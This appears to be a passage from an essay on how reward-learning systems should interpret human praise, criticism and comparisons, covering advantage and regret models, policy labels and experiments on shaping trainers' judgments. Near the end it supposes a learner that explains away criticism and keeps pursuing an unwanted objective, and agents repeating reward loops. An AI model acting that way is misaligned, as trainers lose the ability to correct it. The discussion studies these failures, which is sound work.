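Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to write down such models. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed. Each option c stands for something the robot could do, and the person picks it with probability

exp(β r(c)) / sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all options c′

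Here r(c) is the total reward of the behavior that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot works backward from the choice to the reward functions that would make it likely. For example, if someone switches the robot off when they could have done nothing, the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. The framework also treats a programmer's handwritten reward function as a choice, which is evidence of what the programmer wants but is reliable only in the situations the programmer had in mind.

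For praise and criticism, +1 stands for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do. Jeon and colleagues base this on the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge performance relative to their expectations. They don't specify where the expectation comes from, so this is where the learner's policy could enter. If the trainer expects the average result of the current policy, the probability of praise becomes

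1 / (1 + exp(−βA))

where A is the advantage. With β at 1, the trainer would praise the detour 73 percent of the time when the state value is 4, but only 2 percent of the time when it is 9. The same fixed reward, 10 points at the goal, explains both.

A trainer's expectation doesn't have to match the policy. In the virtual-dog experiment, people punished a dog that was doing no worse than usual, so they may have expected it to improve. A program could estimate this expectation along with the reward. It would also need to include silence as a third option, because the set of possible feedback contains only praise and criticism.

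### Comparisons need a model too

When a person compares two recordings, a standard that applies equally to both cancels out, but learning from the comparison still requires knowing what the person was comparing. In the 2022 model by Knox and colleagues, people prefer the recording with less regret. The regret of a step is the negative of its optimal advantage, so a recording of perfect decisions has a regret of 0.

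Suppose a safe option gives 0 points, and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so taking it is the better decision. Someone who judges by regret will prefer a recording of the gamble to one of the safe option, even if the gamble lost. A program built on the assumption that people judge by total reward would then rate losing 10 points above getting 0.

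Someone who judges by total reward and never makes a mistake prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. They would make the same choices if the prize were 9 points, even though the gamble would then be a bad decision, so no number of these choices can show whether to gamble. But Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always leads to a reward function whose best policies are the right ones.

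In a study of how people actually choose, 50 people who had learned the scoring rules of a delivery game made 1,812 choices. On average, the regret model fitted these choices better than the total-reward model did, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). But neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for total reward and 50 percent for guessing.

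### A correcting signal or a lasting objective

Interpreting feedback as an advantage avoids these failures by using each judgment to adjust the policy and then discarding it. When the trainer leaves, the program has a learned policy but no objective for evaluating new behavior. The policy alone may be enough if the task never changes.

Suppose roadworks then close the short way and lengthen the detour from two steps to four. With a discount factor of 0.5, the detour is now worth 1.25, and the long way is still worth 2.5. A program that has learned the reward of 10 at the goal can recalculate these values and take the long way, but one that stored the last advantages, −4 for the detour and −6.5 for the long way, will take the detour. Those scores share a baseline and were correct when the trainer gave them, but they depend on the old route lengths.

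A fixed reward can carry over to new conditions, but only if the feedback reflects one. Storing praise as reward doesn't turn it into a lasting objective. A more promising approach, which the framework of Jeon and colleagues allows, is to interpret the judgments with the advantage or regret model and then look for the reward that would explain them.

Even this may not be enough, because Knox and colleagues count a reward function as correct if it gives the right optimal policies in one environment, and several reward functions can do that. The optimal advantage itself is one of them. At the fork, it gives −5 for the detour and −7.5 for the long way, so a program that used it as the reward would also make the wrong choice after the roadworks. In their experiments, they limited the reward to a weighted sum of features such as coins and road surfaces, which helps to exclude solutions of this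 kind. However, the true reward may depend on something the designer left out.

Judgments from more situations can also narrow the range of possible rewards. In a case study by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A handwritten reward worked in two training environments, but other rewards that fitted equally well led to very different movements in two new ones. After one improved movement and one comparison, all the remaining rewards produced the right behavior in all four environments.

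Another solution is to separate defining the task from guiding the policy. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes methods such as TAMER, which replace the task's reward with predicted human feedback, from Advise and COACH, which use the feedback to guide the policy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise and multiplies the action probabilities learned from the task's reward by those inferred from the trainer. If there are two actions and the good one has a probability of 60 percent from the reward and 70 percent from the trainer, its combined probability is 78 percent after normalization. The task's reward remains after the trainer leaves. But this approach requires a good reward function, and the trainer may have been needed because nobody could write one.

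### Keeping the context with the judgment

Storing the policy with each judgment is often easy, because the program can access its own action probabilities. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, tested a similar idea on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Their method takes into account which policy produced each recording, whereas the method they compared it with assumes the best policy produced every recording. That assumption can lead a program to attribute poor results to bad luck when a bad policy caused them.

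The researchers mixed recordings from policies with success rates of 20 and 50 percent. When each recording appeared in only one comparison, success across the six tasks averaged about 66 percent with policy labels and 40 percent without. The labels seem to explain part of this gain. When they replaced the labels with a crude guess, performance fell slightly on more uniform recordings and much more on mixed ones.

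The feedback in these experiments came from a program that always compared behavior with the best policy, so its standard never changed. For a human trainer, the useful label may be the behavior the person has recently watched, which can differ from the policy in the recording. A system that collects human feedback should therefore store both.

Accurate beliefs about what the learner can do also help judges, though not always. Dandekar and colleagues simulated judges who assumed that a learner near a cliff made a certain share of its moves at random. When the learner made no random moves, judges who knew this produced a policy that earned 7.92 points on average, compared with 3.47 for judges who assumed that half its moves were random. When half the moves were random, judges who knew this again did better than those who assumed none were (−7.36 against −8.45). But when 10 percent were random,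 judges who assumed none were did better than those with accurate beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges typical examples of the learner's current behavior before each round of comparisons, and they warn that hiding its failures would manipulate the judges. In theory, however, they would ideally have judges consider what the learner will be able to do after training. Showing current examples may therefore make the judgments more suitable for now but outdated sooner, so it becomes more important to record when people made each judgment and which policy they were judging.

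If that information is missing, discarding old judgments is safer than averaging them with new ones. The program should discard by date, across all actions, so that it doesn't keep old praise for actions the learner has stopped taking. The learner must then try some abandoned actions again to get new judgments. Reweighting the old judgments instead avoids some of this repetition, but only if the program recorded the probabilities of its earlier actions.

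### The discount factor and the ending are part of the objective

The right discount factor depends on how the feedback is interpreted. If the feedback scores actions against one frozen policy, the learner needs the trainer's own discount factor. If it gives exact optimal advantages, any discount factor works. Generous praise calls for a myopic learner or, if it mainly rewards progress, a continuing task. One-step comparisons based on total reward cannot reveal the discount factor, so Knox and colleagues point out that it would have to accompany the data.

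Fixed standards don't remove the problem with endings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compare recordings by total reward. Participants followed the instructions fairly well, but a program that assumed they compared recordings this way often failed to learn a good reward. The researchers suspected that too few comparisons showed how much an ending was worth. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one recording reached the goal early and the other did not end, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behavior more often. Someone who collects comparisons for a task that ends should therefore include such pairs.

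### Finding out how a particular trainer judges

A program could fit several interpretations to one person's feedback and keep the one that predicts it best. But ordinary comparisons may do little to distinguish the interpretations. If a person's choices favored regret over total reward by the average amount in Knox and colleagues' data, 45 choices would give odds of only about 9 to 1 for regret.

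Questions for which the interpretations of feedback predict different answers would reveal more about how a trainer gives it. A trainer could score the same action once after poor play and once after good play, two conditions that the virtual-dog experiment tested with separate groups. A change from praise to criticism would be hard to explain with a fixed reward. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type of feedback that should tell the robot most about the reward, and designers could use the same calculation to choose questions about the trainer. The answers may become outdated, since some trainers change their style during a session.

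### Changing the people instead of the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make people's judgments fit the model the program assumes. Participants learned the scoring rules of the delivery game and then compared short recordings. The target model was total reward for some groups and regret for others. The table shows how many choices matched the target model in the control group and after the intervention.

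| Intervention | Target: total reward | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score with each recording | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the score worked for both models, but it requires the true reward function, which a real project would not have. The groups in this test had 39 to 43 people. Teaching also worked for both models within the same game. In the new game, it worked only for total reward, and participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused. The researchers suspect mental fatigue. Training on regret also had less room to improve results because untrained people were already closer to regret.

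The simplest intervention replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Only the question about outcomes had a statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging significantly shifted choices toward those based on regret instead. Small changes in wording can therefore affect people's choices, but not always as the designer intended.

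The teaching experiments had 10 people per group and the main question experiment had 9. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the first teaching experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. The statistical tests counted each person's roughly 50 choices separately, so they may overstate how well the results apply to other people.

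Neither total reward nor regret depends on the learner's current policy, so people who consistently followed either would have a fixed standard. But participants judged isolated recordings and never watched a learner improve. The training may help people choose a standard but not keep that standard from rising over weeks of practice. In the first teaching experiment, people trained on regret agreed with their rule more than those trained on total reward did (6.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Asking people to follow a rule they disagree with may make their answers more consistent but less useful as a guide to what they want.

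### The case for a simpler assumption

A more detailed model of the trainer can also be wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot misunderstands how people choose, it may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand. A program can easily make this mistake because it can't observe which options a person had in mind and may assume the wrong ones.

A program that interprets feedback flexibly can fail to respond to criticism. Suppose a trainer starts to criticize the detour. The program may infer that the trainer now expects more, or that the trainer has changed their mind about where the learner should go. If it can always raise its estimate of the trainer's expectations, it can attribute any criticism to those expectations and continue to pursue an objective the trainer no longer wants. Treating the criticism as a lower reward would at least make the program respond.

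A fixed reward is also easier to inspect. In a small task, developers can list the scores, add them up around each loop and find the loops an agent would gain reward by repeating. It is harder to check a model that also includes the trainer's expectations, reliability, discount factor and tendency to give no feedback, because different combinations of these can explain the same feedback.

The simpler assumption sometimes works well, too. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a method that learned an ordinary reward function beat the one with policy labels on three of the six tasks with mixed recordings, though two of these differences were only about one percentage point. With enough human choices, both of Knox and colleagues' models led to near-optimal behavior in the delivery game. But the total-reward model needed extra comparisons to work, and it did worse than random behavior without them.

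A simple reward is therefore a reasonable starting point if developers check it for loops that an agent could repeat to collect reward, and test whether the trainer's standard changes with the policy. They should still keep the original judgments, with their dates and the policies being judged, because this information can't be recovered from a reward model fitted without it.
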